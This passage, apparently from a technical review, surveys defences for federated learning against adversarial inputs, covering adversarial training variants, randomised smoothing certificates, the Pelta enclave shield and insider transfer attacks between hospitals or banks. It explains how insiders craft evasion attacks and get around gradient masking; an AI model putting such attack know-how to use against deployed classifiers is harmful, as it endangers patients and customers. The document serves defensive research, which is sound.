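The idea is that a very high adversarial loss indicates a client whose model has drifted far towards its own data, so slightly reducing that client's influence should keep the average closer to what the clients have in common. In the experiments, the clients' models did stay closer to the average late in training. Reversing the rule to favour clients with a high loss made results worse. Applying the original rule to ordinary training lowered clean accuracy, which suggests that the benefit is specific to adversarial training.

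SFAT's gains were fairly consistent but small. With 10 to 50 clients on uneven CIFAR-10 data, it raised robust accuracy against 20-step PGD by 1.4 to 3.0 percentage points. The supporting theory is less conclusive because it assumes a loss with a single minimum, which deep networks do not have, and even under that assumption it does not guarantee faster federated training.

The ranking rule may also give odd results when hospitals differ in size. Suppose one hospital has 10% of the records and a loss of 2.0, and another has 60% and a loss of 0.5. Multiplying share by loss gives 0.2 and 0.3, so the server would favour the small hospital even though its loss is four times as high. The server also relies on clients to report their losses truthfully, so a dishonest client could gain influence by reporting a low one.

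### Using the distance to the decision boundary

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*, changed how much each image counts. Their method, DBFAT, counts the PGD steps $d_i$ needed to make the model misclassify image $i$. An image that needs few steps is close to the decision boundary and gets a larger weight:

$$\rho_i = 1 - \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}$$

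In a batch of four images that need 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps, the weights are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The differences shrink in larger batches. In a batch of 32 images that need 5 steps on average, an image that needs 1 step gets a weight of 0.99 and one that needs 10 gets 0.94.

The second part of DBFAT therefore probably matters more. It compares the client's model $f^{\text{loc}}$ with the global model $f^{\text{glo}}$:

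$$\rho \cdot \text{CE}\left(f^{\text{loc}}(x_{\text{adv}}), y\right) + \beta \cdot \text{KL}\left(f^{\text{loc}}(x_{\text{adv}}) \,\|\, f^{\text{glo}}(x)\right)$$

CE is the usual classification loss. KL measures how far the local model's probabilities for the altered image are from the global model's probabilities for the original. The global model has learned from every client, so its predictions should be less biased towards one client's common classes. $\beta$ sets how closely the local model must match those predictions.

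Before proposing DBFAT, Zhang and colleagues combined five existing types of adversarial training with four ways of averaging models. On uneven data, the choice of averaging method usually made little difference. With FedAvg, clean accuracy ranged from 47% to 61% depending on the type of adversarial training, while average robust accuracy over four attacks stayed between 27% and 29%. The team reported that DBFAT outperformed the existing methods on both even and uneven data.

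### Comparing the gains

Each team tested its method with different splits, attacks or budgets, so the final accuracies do not show which method is best. Chen and Zhu and their colleagues both used uneven CIFAR-10 data and two of the same attacks, 20-step PGD and AutoAttack, a stronger test that combines several kinds of attack. But they split the data differently, so the gains in the table are meaningful only within each study:

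| Study and method | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, plain adversarial training | 47.0% | 26.7% | 22.5% |
| Chen and colleagues, CalFAT | 64.7% | 31.1% | 22.9% |
| Zhu and colleagues, plain adversarial training | 58.1% | 32.6% | 29.2% |
| Zhu and colleagues, SFAT | 63.4% | 37.1% | 31.7% |

Under AutoAttack, CalFAT's gain in robust accuracy almost disappears, and SFAT's shrinks from 4.6 points to 2.5. CalFAT's main benefit is an 18-point gain in clean accuracy, which could matter more for a diagnostic model than a few points of robustness.

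The results for plain adversarial training differ even more between studies on SVHN, where Zhu and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 91.5% and Chen and colleagues measured 19.6%. In the second study, robust accuracy against PGD was also about 20%, as would happen if the model gave nearly every image the same answer. Comparing a new method with a baseline that failed to train can make the method look better than it is.

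Results for TRADES, the method with an adjustable trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, also conflict. On uneven CIFAR-10 data, switching to TRADES raised clean accuracy from 57% to 64% in one of Zhu and colleagues' experiments but lowered it slightly in Chen and colleagues' tests. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem across research on robust federated learning, where data sets, splits, attacks and metrics vary so much that it is hard to assess methods or judge their practical relevance.

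The main experiments on these five methods used digits, letters and everyday photographs, with no medical scans or financial records. Most varied only the mix of labels across clients. Luo and colleagues' test, which used five styles of digits, is the closest equivalent to hospitals with different scanners, but it did not include an attacker with the model's parameters.

### Clients with limited hardware

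Adversarial training requires a lot of computation from every client, and uneven data increase the amount. In Shah and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, adversarial training took 800 rounds instead of 300, with one pass over the data in each. Ten PGD steps make each pass take about 11 times as much computation, so the whole run needs roughly 29 times as much as ordinary federated training. In a federation that waits for every update, a hospital with an old graphics card would hold up the others.

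FedRBN, which Hong and colleagues proposed in 2021, lets some clients skip adversarial training. It relies on batch normalisation, a type of network layer that subtracts a stored average from each feature and divides by a stored standard deviation. For example, a feature might average 4 on normal scans, with a standard deviation of 2, but average 6 on attacked ones. A layer that stores statistics only from normal scans turns the typical attacked value into (6 − 4)/2 = 1 instead of 0, and this shift carries over to later layers. Clients with enough computing power for adversarial training send their statistics to those without it. The statistics are tiny compared with the whole model, but they reflect the sender's patients and equipment, so they may not work well at another hospital.

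In Chen and colleagues' comparison on uneven CIFAR-10 data, FedRBN had 26.3% robust accuracy against 20-step PGD, close to the 26.7% of plain federated adversarial training. They acknowledged that FedRBN addresses a different problem, and the comparison does not show how well it protects clients that train only on clean data.

FedProphet instead divides the network into modules, so that a client with little memory can train one part at a time. But an attack on the finished model passes through all the modules, and a small disturbance in the first can grow in the later ones. Each module must therefore resist changes in the previous module's output.

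Sylva (2025) starts from a pretrained model and adjusts only a small share of its parameters, which reduces the size of the updates and the memory needed for training. It does not reduce the computation needed to make adversarial inputs as much, because each PGD step on an image still requires a forward and backward pass through the whole network.

### Accuracy, fairness and privacy

Federated adversarial training can also reduce clean accuracy. On uneven CIFAR-10 data, the VGG-9 network of Shah and colleagues had 86% clean accuracy after ordinary training and 68.5% after adversarial training. The model for EMNIST, a handwriting dataset, gained 1.5 points, so the effect depends on the task. A hospital federation could not assume that its own model would avoid a loss of accuracy.

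The protection is also unequal. For one randomly chosen client, Zhang and colleagues found that both clean and robust accuracy were lower on rare classes than on common ones. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, local models trained without their correction sometimes scored 0% on rare classes. At a hospital, the rare class may be the disease that doctors most need to find. SFAT could make this worse for a hospital with unusual patients, because it reduces the influence of clients with a high adversarial loss. Zhu and colleagues found that different clients had the most weight at different points in training, but an unusual hospital could still lose influence in most rounds.

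Adversarial training may also weaken the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect. Research in 2022 found that adversarially trained models in a federation can leak more about the training data. Whoever runs the server is well placed to exploit this, because the server normally receives each client's update separately. Secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the combined update, would reduce the exposure but would also interfere with aggregation rules such as Krum and Trimmed Mean, which need the individual updates.

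## Guaranteed robustness and hidden gradients, 2021 onwards

Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness. A model that resists 20-step PGD may still fail against AutoAttack or an attack not yet invented. From 2021, researchers brought a method with a mathematical guarantee of robustness into federated learning. Others tried to hide the gradients that a dishonest client needs to craft adversarial inputs, or to have the server exclude clients that behave suspiciously.

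### How randomised smoothing works

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard form of randomised smoothing in 2019. It can be added to any classifier $f$. To classify an X-ray $x$, a hospital makes many copies of it, adds fresh random noise to each copy, runs $f$ on all of them and takes the most common answer:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\left(f(x+\delta) = c\right), \quad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

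Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value. A small change to the X-ray cannot shift the vote much, because the noisy copies of the altered and unaltered X-rays largely overlap. If the top class gets a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up gets $p_B$, no change with an $L_2$ norm below $R$ can alter the answer:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

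The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of the bell curve, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ is 0.25 and at least 90% of the copies are classified as pneumonia. The runner-up class then has at most 10%, and the radius is at least 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32.

The formula is based on the worst case, a classifier whose decision boundary is flat and at right angles to the attacker's change. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the pneumonia side, the X-ray is 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.32, from that boundary, and moving the X-ray by 0.32 would split the vote evenly. No other classifier with the same vote can change its answer after a smaller move.

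A hospital can only estimate $p_A$ by sampling. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, used 100,000 noisy copies per certificate and accepted a 0.1% chance of error. At those settings, about 90,300 copies must receive the same label before the hospital can claim that $p_A$ is at least 0.9.

A wrong diagnosis can also have a large radius, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a radius of at least a stated size.

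### How little the radius covers

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing each by 0.03, a typical limit for attacks on photographs, gives a change with an $L_2$ norm of 0.03 × √150,528 = 11.6, which is 36 times the radius in the example. The certificate would cover a change of 0.03 to only about 114 of the values, or a change of a fifth of one brightness step to all of them. The perturbations that Ma and colleagues used against medical models may have been as small as half a step per value, but even those would have a norm of about 0.76 in an image of this size.

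Adding more noise does not solve the problem. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies agree, the estimated radius is only about 3.8 times the noise's standard deviation, σ. Certifying a radius of 11.6 would therefore require a σ of about 3, three times the range from black to white. A σ of 0.25 is already 64 brightness steps, which could keep the network from detecting a faint lesion.

However, the guarantee holds within its radius against every attacker, including an insider who knows the parameters and the noise level. The calculation also does not use gradients, so gradient masking cannot inflate a certificate the way it can inflate a PGD test result.

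The computing time depends on whether the user needs the certificate or only the vote. Alfarra and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each input to pick the top class. On a computer that classifies 1,000 images a second, this takes a tenth of a second, whereas the full certificate takes 100 seconds. A radiology department could probably wait that long for some scans. A bank that must approve a card payment immediately could use the vote and compute certificates later for a sample of payments. But Gaussian noise turns yes/no fields into fractions, and an $L_2$ radius is a poor measure of what a change costs a fraudster.

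### Smoothing in federated training

A classifier that has never seen noisy images usually does badly on them, so the radii are small. Chen, Goldhahn and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably-Robust Federated Adversarial Learning via Randomized Smoothing*, had each client train for smoothing before the server averaged the models. They were a different team from the one behind CalFAT, and to their knowledge the first to attempt certified robustness in federated learning. Each client looks for a change that fools the smoothed version of its model, adds noise to the altered image, and trains on the result:

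$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert \hat{x}-x \rVert_2 \le \epsilon} -\log\left[\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\, F_\theta(\hat{x}+\delta)\right]_y$$

$F_\theta$ gives the model's class probabilities, and the expression in square brackets is the average probability of the correct class $y$ over the noise.

AlexNet was trained on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 simulated devices, a tenth of which took part in each of 150 rounds. Certified accuracy was slightly lower than with central training. Models trained with more noise had lower certified accuracy at small radii but kept some at larger radii. Adversarial training without noise gave poor certified accuracy, little better than ordinary training.

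Chen and colleagues also found that uneven data had almost no effect, which seems to contradict the losses that Shah and colleagues measured. But the test was mild, because half of each device's images came from one class and the rest were spread over the other nine. This split scores 0.8 on the distance measure of Zhao and colleagues, a level at which ordinary training had lost little accuracy. The devices also held 500 images each, or 500,000 in total. This is ten times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, so many devices must have shared images.

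The team compared two ways of finding the altered images, back-propagation and estimating the gradient from the model's outputs on noisy copies. Estimating the gradient made training two to three times faster with no visible loss of certified accuracy. But each estimate used only two noisy copies, which is too few to approximate a gradient with 3,072 entries well. Because such poor estimates worked as well as back-propagation, the results suggest that the noise provided most of the benefit. The team did not train a model on noise alone, which would have tested this.

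### Federation and personalisation

Alfarra and colleagues studied when joining a federation improves certified robustness. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and MNIST and certified it against rotations, shifts and changes to pixel values. For rotation, the hospital would turn each copy by a random angle instead of adding noise to the pixels. If the standard deviation of the angle is 10 degrees and 95% of the copies get the same answer, the same formula certifies that answer against any rotation of up to 16.4 degrees.

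This range is much more useful than the one for pixels, because the attacker controls one number instead of 150,528. It would cover some of the changes a dermatologist can make by tilting a camera, but not any edits they make to the file.

With four clients, each had enough data to train a robust model alone. With 10 or 20 clients, each had less data, and federated training improved certified robustness to rotation by over 20% compared with local training. Local training also left a larger gap between the best and worst clients.

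The experiments on personalisation may be more relevant to hospitals. Ten clients first trained a shared model for ordinary accuracy, without noise or rotation. Each then fine-tuned its copy on its own data, altered with the type of change it wanted the model to resist. This greatly improved certified accuracy. For small changes, the fine-tuned models also clearly outperformed models trained robustly on local data from the start. For larger changes, the advantage disappeared with 10 clients but grew again with 100, when each client had little data.

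A consortium that worked this way would not have to agree on one perturbation budget before training, which Avent and colleagues had seen as a difficulty. Too much personalisation can do harm, however. Alfarra and colleagues also trained models with a penalty for moving away from the average:

$$\min_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda L_i(\theta_i) + (1-\lambda)\lVert \theta_i - \bar{\theta}\rVert_2^2$$

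$L_i$ is client $i$'s loss, $\bar{\theta}$ is the average model, and a higher $\lambda$ lets clients differ more. Nearly every value of $\lambda$ tested gave more robust models than plain federated training, but the lowest, 0.1, was best in the main tests.

All these clients held random shares of the same data. Alfarra and colleagues argue that an even split favours local training, so the benefit of federation should be at least as large under other splits. This is not certain, because a hospital that sees only a few conditions has an easier task when it trains and tests on its own patients.

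In this literature, "certified" can refer to guarantees against different kinds of attack. The 2023 survey *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* uses "certified robustness" for guarantees that a prediction would stay the same if malicious clients had altered some of their training data. One method for providing such a guarantee trains several global models on random subsets of clients and takes a majority vote. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) derives a certificate for averaging answers when an adversary has corrupted some of them. Neither guarantee covers altered inputs, such as a patient's modified scan.

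### Hiding part of the model

An insider can run PGD because the server sends it the whole model. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber, 2023) describes Pelta, which keeps the model's first layers in a protected area of the client's processor. The client can still classify images, but its operating system cannot read what happens inside that area.

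Hiding the first layers is enough to interrupt the gradient calculation. If $u$ is the output of the hidden layers, the chain rule gives:

$$\nabla_x L = \left(\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}\right)^{\top} \nabla_u L$$

The attacker can compute $\nabla_u L$ from the visible layers but lacks the first factor. Suppose an image has two pixels and the hidden layer computes $u_1 = x_1 + 2x_2$ and $u_2 = 3x_1 - x_2$. If $\nabla_u L$ is (0.5, −1), the gradient for the pixels is (−2.5, 2), so the attacker should darken the first pixel and brighten the second. The attacker cannot work this out from 0.5 and −1 alone. Hiding a middle layer instead would be useless, because the attacker could read the correct gradients on its input side.

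Pelta was designed for TrustZone, the protected area in many Arm processors. TrustZone may have only 30 MB of memory, while large image models can exceed 500 MB. For ViT-L/16, a vision transformer that cuts an image into patches, the part that Pelta hides takes about 15 MB and is 1.3% of the model. For BiT, a large convolutional network, it takes 65 KB.

Queyrut and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified images from each of three data sets. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031, robust accuracy without and then with the shield was:

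| Model | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 1.2% → 99.2% | 0% → 90.6% |
| ResNet-56 | 0% → 81.3% | 0% → 57.1% |
| BiT-M-R101x3 | 0% → 74.1% | 0% → 57.3% |

APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size. The team also tested a pair of models, ViT-L/16 and BiT, with one chosen at random to classify each image. When an attack targeted both models at once, robust accuracy was 27.2% with neither shielded and 98.8% with both shielded. When only ViT-L/16 was shielded, the attack concentrated on BiT and cut BiT's accuracy to 0.3%.

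The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* found the trade-off unclear because Pelta's clean accuracy was missing. It cited an earlier paper, *Pelta* (2023). Queyrut and colleagues list clean accuracy, and the shield should not change it, since the model computes the same answers with or without the shield.

A more serious doubt is whether the tested attack was strong enough. Pelta deliberately masks gradients, and Athalye and colleagues had already shown how to get around masking by replacing the blocked step with an approximation. Queyrut and colleagues' attacker knew about the shield but replaced the hidden step with a randomly initialised one. Even so, APGD fooled ResNet-56 on 43% of the images. The team suggests that convolutional networks are easier targets because the gradient at the first visible layer still shows where in the image each part belongs.

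Queyrut and colleagues left better approximations of the hidden gradients to future work. An attacker could train a replacement for the hidden layers, or copy the first layers of a public model. The second option should worry hospitals that use networks pre-trained on ImageNet. Bortsova and colleagues found that attacks on such networks can also transfer without any gradients from the victim. Queyrut and colleagues acknowledge that Pelta offers no defence against black-box attacks, so an insider can also query the shielded model without limit on its own machine.

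During training, an attacker has little time before the server replaces the model, but a hospital may use the finished model for months.

Switching in and out of the protected area takes from microseconds to milliseconds, a delay that would probably be tolerable when reading a scan or approving a payment. But the team simulated the shield by withholding values from the attacker, and did not time a real device. Every member would need suitable processors, and the server would need a secure way to send the hidden parameters to each member. The design assumes that nobody can break into the protected area, and does not cover side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use. A hospital insider may have physical access to the machine for long enough to carry out such an attack.

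### Screening clients

*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* lists three other defences under evasion. None of them checks inputs while the model is in use, as Ma and colleagues' detector did, or cleans inputs before the model processes them, as researchers have tried with medical images.

*FedDef* (2022) protects the training data of networks that detect computer intrusions. An attacker can reconstruct a client's traffic records from the gradients the client uploads, then alter the records to evade detection, so the client uploads gradients computed from invented data instead. On one data set, reconstructed malicious traffic had an anomaly score of 0.27 without the defence, just below the alarm level of 0.30, and 1.06 with it. According to the review, the defence reduced accuracy by at most 2.6 points. An insider who already has the model and some malicious traffic of their own does not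 need to reconstruct another client's traffic.

The review recommends RobFL, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2024, against evasion attacks when data are evenly distributed across clients. Clients train the model to keep the classes further apart, and the server drops clients whose updates point in unusual directions. By the review's figures, RobFL raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 0.71% to 1.26% against 20-step PGD and lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point. Shah and colleagues reached over 40% robust accuracy with plain federated adversarial training on evenly distributed data.

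For uneven data, the review prefers USD-FL, the subject of *Mitigating Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning-Based Signal Classifiers* (2023). The server runs every client's model on a small reserve set and compares their raw class scores using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of scores must move to match another. It leaves out clients whose scores are too far from the rest. In tests on radio signals, the review reports these results against PGD:

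| Clients' data | Accuracy, best earlier defence | Accuracy, USD-FL | Honest clients flagged, earlier defence | Honest clients flagged, USD-FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 52.1% | 74.1% | 12.9% | 0.0% |
| Uneven | 39.2% | 62.5% | 15.7% | 0.3% |

The attack in these tests was poisoning, so the word "evasion" is misleading. Malicious clients used PGD to alter their training data, which damaged the shared model. The paper describes its results as resilience against data poisoning.

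The check requires little computation from the server, but it needs representative data, which hospitals may be unable to share, and access to individual client models, which secure aggregation would hide. A client who knew about the check could also try to keep its scores on ordinary signals close to everyone else's. An insider planning evasion can avoid the check even more easily by training honestly and later using their copy of the finished model to alter a scan or a payment.

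## Attacks by one participant on another, 2022 onwards

Krum and Trimmed Mean screen the updates that clients send during training, so they cannot stop a client that trains honestly and later attacks another client. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues warned in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) that federated learning gives attackers access to the model, but researchers began to measure attacks between clients only in 2022. They still disagree about whether federation makes a model easier or harder to attack.

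### What an insider has

Queyrut and colleagues describe an attack in which the insider follows the training protocol, copies the model from its own computer's memory, searches for inputs that the copy gets wrong, and presents them to the victim. Under FedAvg, the victim runs an identical model that gets the same inputs wrong, so the insider needs no test queries.

Kairouz and colleagues observed that an attacker who controls one client may be insignificant in a federation of phones but very powerful in a federation of organisations. This applies to attacks on training, where a single phone's update almost disappears in the average. An evasion attack needs only one copy of the model, and an attacker could get that copy from any member, so each additional member adds risk.

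Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2023) were, to their knowledge, the first to study evasion attacks by one participant on another. Their paper, *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, first circulated in 2022, compares three kinds of training. FedAvg gives the insider white-box access, FedEM (a personalised method from 2021) gives partial knowledge, and separate training by each client allows only black-box attacks.

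FedEM treats each client's data as a mixture of a few underlying types. The clients jointly train one component model $h_m$ for each of the $M$ types, and client $c$ combines the components with its own weights:

$$h_c = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \pi_{c,m}\, h_m$$

Suppose three components estimate the probability of pneumonia in an X-ray as 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and two hospitals that trained together weight these estimates differently. The hospital with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 gets a combined probability of 0.80, while the one with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 gets 0.31.

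### Insiders and outsiders compared

Kim and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 40 clients and had every client attack all the others. They used 10 steps of PGD with an $L_2$ budget of 4.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is an average change of about 0.08 per value, more than twice the common limit of 8/255. They also simulated an outsider, who trained a separate model with FedAvg from a different random seed. The accuracies were:

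| Training | Clean | Attacked by an insider | Attacked by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| Each client alone | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| FedEM | 76% | 13% | 21% |
| FedAvg with adversarial training (FAT) | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| Each client alone, with adversarial training | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| FedEM with adversarial training (pFedDef) | 66% | 48% | 62% |

Against the plain FedAvg model, an outsider's attack worked almost as well as an insider's. Adversarial training protected the model much better against outsiders than against insiders. It raised accuracy under an outsider's attack from 2% to 77%, close to the clean accuracy of 80%, but insiders could still cut accuracy to 30%.

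That gap may be partly due to the outsider's weak attack, which apparently used a substitute model without adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues found that a substitute with adversarial training was much more effective against a defended network than one without. An outsider who knew about the defence could probably have done more damage here too.

The models that clients trained alone lost little accuracy under attack, but they already misclassified most unaltered images. Kim and colleagues also measured clean and robust accuracy on different images, using the victim's data for clean accuracy and altered versions of the attacker's data for robust accuracy. A model specialised in its own client's images would make some mistakes on another client's images even without an attack, so the figures may understate how well local and personalised models resist the alterations.

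### Why a different model helps the victim

Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2024), in *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks*, use a short derivation to explain when an attack transfers. For a small change of size $\epsilon$ along the gradient of the attacker's model, the victim's loss rises by approximately

$$\Delta L \approx \epsilon \, \cos\varphi \, \lVert \nabla_x L_V \rVert_2$$

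Here $\nabla_x L_V$ is the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the input, and $\varphi$ is the angle between that gradient and the attacker's. Suppose an image has two pixels, the victim's gradient is (3, 4) and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. An insider with an exact copy of the victim's model has the same gradient, so the cosine is 1 and the loss rises by 0.5. A substitute model with the gradient (4, 3) has a cosine of 0.96 and raises the loss by 0.48. If the substitute's gradient is (4, −3), the cosine is 0 and the loss does not rise.

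Andreina and colleagues used this idea as a defence against outsiders. Each participant chose its own network and training settings and trained on its own data, and the participants combined their models only when making predictions. This improved robust accuracy by up to about 40% against one of the strongest transfer attacks, while clean accuracy fell by up to 13.5%. A hospital using this defence would have to send each scan to the other hospitals or obtain copies of their models, and sharing copies would bring back the insider problem.

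Kim and colleagues measured how similar the clients' models were in two ways. One was the alignment of the gradients, on a scale where 0 means identical directions. The other was the inter-boundary distance:

$$I_d = \left| N_d(h, x) - N_d(h', x) \right|$$

$N_d(h,x)$ is how far the input $x$ must move in direction $d$ before model $h$'s prediction changes. If the attacker's model's prediction changes after 2 units and the victim's after 5, the distance between their decision boundaries in that direction is 3, and a move of 2.5 units fools only the attacker's model.

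On CIFAR-10, the average distance between clients' decision boundaries in the direction of an attack was 0 for FedAvg, 4.5 for FedEM and 24.0 for clients that trained alone, which matches the order of their robustness to insiders. Adding adversarial training to FedEM, as pFedDef does, increased the distance to 32.7. Kim and colleagues concluded that the combination pushes the clients' models further apart, but the gradient measure barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.85. Adversarial training also moves decision boundaries away from the data, which can increase the distance between them even when the models' gradients point in much the same directions. Some of pFedDef's benefit may therefore come from ordinary robustness.

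### What pFedDef adds and costs

In pFedDef, each client periodically uses its current mixed model to alter a share of its images, then continues FedEM training on the updated dataset. Clients with spare computing power can alter more images to make up for clients that have similar data but less computing power.

For example, two hospitals with 1,000 similar images each might aim to alter half of them. If one hospital cannot alter any and the other can alter up to 700, the second would alter 700, so the federation would train on 35% altered images instead of 25%. In the experiments, sharing the work this way helped most when few clients had computing power to spare.

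Accuracy against insiders was 48% with pFedDef and 30% with FAT, which Kim and colleagues report as a relative gain of 60%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy against insiders rose from 18% to 35% with no loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, however, pFedDef was 14 percentage points less accurate than FAT on clean inputs and 15 points less accurate against outsiders. By these figures, pFedDef would give more correct answers than FAT only if insiders had altered more than 44% of all inputs.

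The protection also depends on how much of the victim's model the insider can reconstruct. The server sends every component to every client, so the insider lacks only the victim's mixing weights. With three components, only two numbers are unknown, because the weights add up to 1. Kim and colleagues partly tested this by having three clients with different data average their alterations. Against FedEM, the joint attack worked better than a single client's attack, but pFedDef still resisted it. A harder test would be to search directly for one alteration that fools all three components.

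Hospitals might get a similar benefit without pFedDef by continuing to train the FAT model on their own data. When Kim and colleagues had clients do this, the model's robustness to insiders rose to about pFedDef's level, although clean accuracy eventually fell as the models overfitted. An insider could respond by using the model from before this extra training to craft attacks, since it may resemble the victim's model more than the insider's own tuned copy does.

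### An attacker with data but no model

Li, Gao and Wang (2023), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, question whether an insider can always get the model. To extract the parameters from Google's Gboard keyboard app, which uses federated learning, an attacker would have to break into the app or decrypt its messages. They therefore assumed that some clients take part honestly, keep their training data and later use it to train a substitute model. This assumption suits phones better than hospitals, whose staff may control the servers that run the model.

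They divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 100 clients and attacked a ResNet-50 with 10 steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255. Their transfer rate counts only images that both models classify correctly before the attack and that fool the substitute afterwards. It is the share of these that also fool the target. With substitutes trained on the full data, the rates were:

| How the attacker trained the substitute | Federated target | Centrally trained target |
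|---|---|---|
| Centrally | 71.9% | 91.5% |
| By federated training | 99.8% | 97.7% |

Li and colleagues concluded that federated models resist transfer attacks better than central ones. The first row supports this, but in the second row the advantage disappears when the attacker imitates federated training. An attacker can do that on one computer by dividing the data among simulated clients. The division doesn't have to match the target's, since substitute models trained on a different random split worked about equally well. The federated model's advantage seems to have come mainly from the attacker using the wrong training method.

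The attacker did not need much data either. With extra variations of the training images, data from 5% of clients gave a transfer rate of 70%, and data from 7% gave a rate of 80%. In a federation of ten clients, closer in size to a group of hospitals, one client's data gave a rate above 60%. A substitute model trained on other images from the same distribution was less effective, as Bortsova and colleagues had found with medical images.

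Li and colleagues attribute the resistance to scattered data and averaging. The transfer rate fell both when they spread the data over more clients and when the server averaged more clients in each round. More uneven data also lowered the rate for ResNet-50, but it had no clear effect on a smaller network in two of the unevenness tests. They made these comparisons with centrally trained substitutes, so scattering the data more may simply have made the target less like the substitute.

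Their theory does not show that attacks transfer less to federated models. They derive a lower bound on the similarity of the two models' gradients, find that the bound is smaller for a federated target, and infer that attacks transfer less. But a smaller lower bound does not imply less similarity, and the gradients could still be more similar when the target is federated. Their argument about averaging applies to combining the outputs of several models, whereas FedAvg averages parameters to produce a single model, which can still be fooled.

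Li and colleagues also compared federated and central models, adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, under white-box attack. They stopped the central model's training early so that both models had about 80% clean accuracy. The federated model then had 36.4% robust accuracy and the central model 23.3%. However, an organisation that could pool the data would have no reason to stop early, and the fully trained central model reached 89.5% clean and 46.1% robust accuracy, compared with the federated model's 81.1% and 39.1%.

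The result on ImageNet200, a larger set of photographs, is more favourable to federation. The fully trained federated model had 41.1% robust accuracy, compared with 32.8% for the central model, and the two had nearly the same clean accuracy.

### A theorem about differences in data

In August 2026, Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, tried to connect transfer to the clients' data. They studied FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that penalises each client for moving far from the global model during local training. In their threat model, attacker and victim use their own locally updated models, which can differ. The theorem bounds the difference between the two models' losses on the same altered input $x'$:

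$$\left| L_A(x') - L_V(x') \right| \le \iota\,\eta \left( \sum_{c=1}^{C} \left| p_V(c) - p_A(c) \right| \right) \left( \sum_{l=0}^{m-1} b^{\,l}\, G_l \right)$$

$L_A$ and $L_V$ are the attacker's and victim's losses, and $p_A(c)$ and $p_V(c)$ are the shares of class $c$ in their data. The constant $\iota$ limits how fast the loss can change with the parameters, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $m$ is the number of local steps. $G_l$ is the largest gradient of the attacker's model $l$ steps before the last one, and $b$ determines how differences between the models grow from step to step. The published formula has a plus sign between the two sums, and its class differences would cancel to zero. The version here follows the derivation and the distance used in the experiments.

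The proof assumes that both clients receive the same global model. At each local step, differences in their class mixes move their parameters apart, and the smoothness of the loss limits how much this can change the result. If 10% of the victim's patients are sick and 50% of the attacker's are, the class distance is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. If the two mixes are identical, the bound is zero.

The proof makes the strong assumption that each class looks the same at every client. In practice, two hospitals with the same share of sick patients would still train different models if they had different scanners. The theorem is also uninformative when all clients use the averaged global model, because the loss gap is then zero whatever their data.

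Even where the assumptions hold, an upper bound on the difference between two models' losses cannot show that a participant is safe because its data differs from the attacker's. It can only guarantee that an attack transfers when their data is similar. Suppose a model classifies patients as sick or healthy, so an answer is wrong whenever its loss exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. The attacker's own model has a loss of 5 on an altered scan. If the bound is 0.5, the victim's loss must be at least 4.5, so the attack is certain to succeed. If the bound is 6, the victim's loss could be anywhere from 0 to 11, so the attack might fail or might work better than on the attacker's model.

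With many local steps, the bound quickly becomes too large to be useful. If $b$ is 1.01, the powers of $b$ over 500 steps add up to about 14,000.

Xiong and colleagues tested the relationship on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with 10 or 100 clients. The gap in loss tended to grow with the difference in class mix, with rank correlations above 0.4 and 0.5. But even with uneven data, undefended models stayed below 1% accuracy under attack.

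Uneven data harmed defended models much more. Under one of the four attacks, the accuracy of a VGG-11 network with federated adversarial training on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.6% on even data to 47.5% on uneven data. Its clean accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 86.1%. The damage to adversarial training outweighed any protection from differences between clients.

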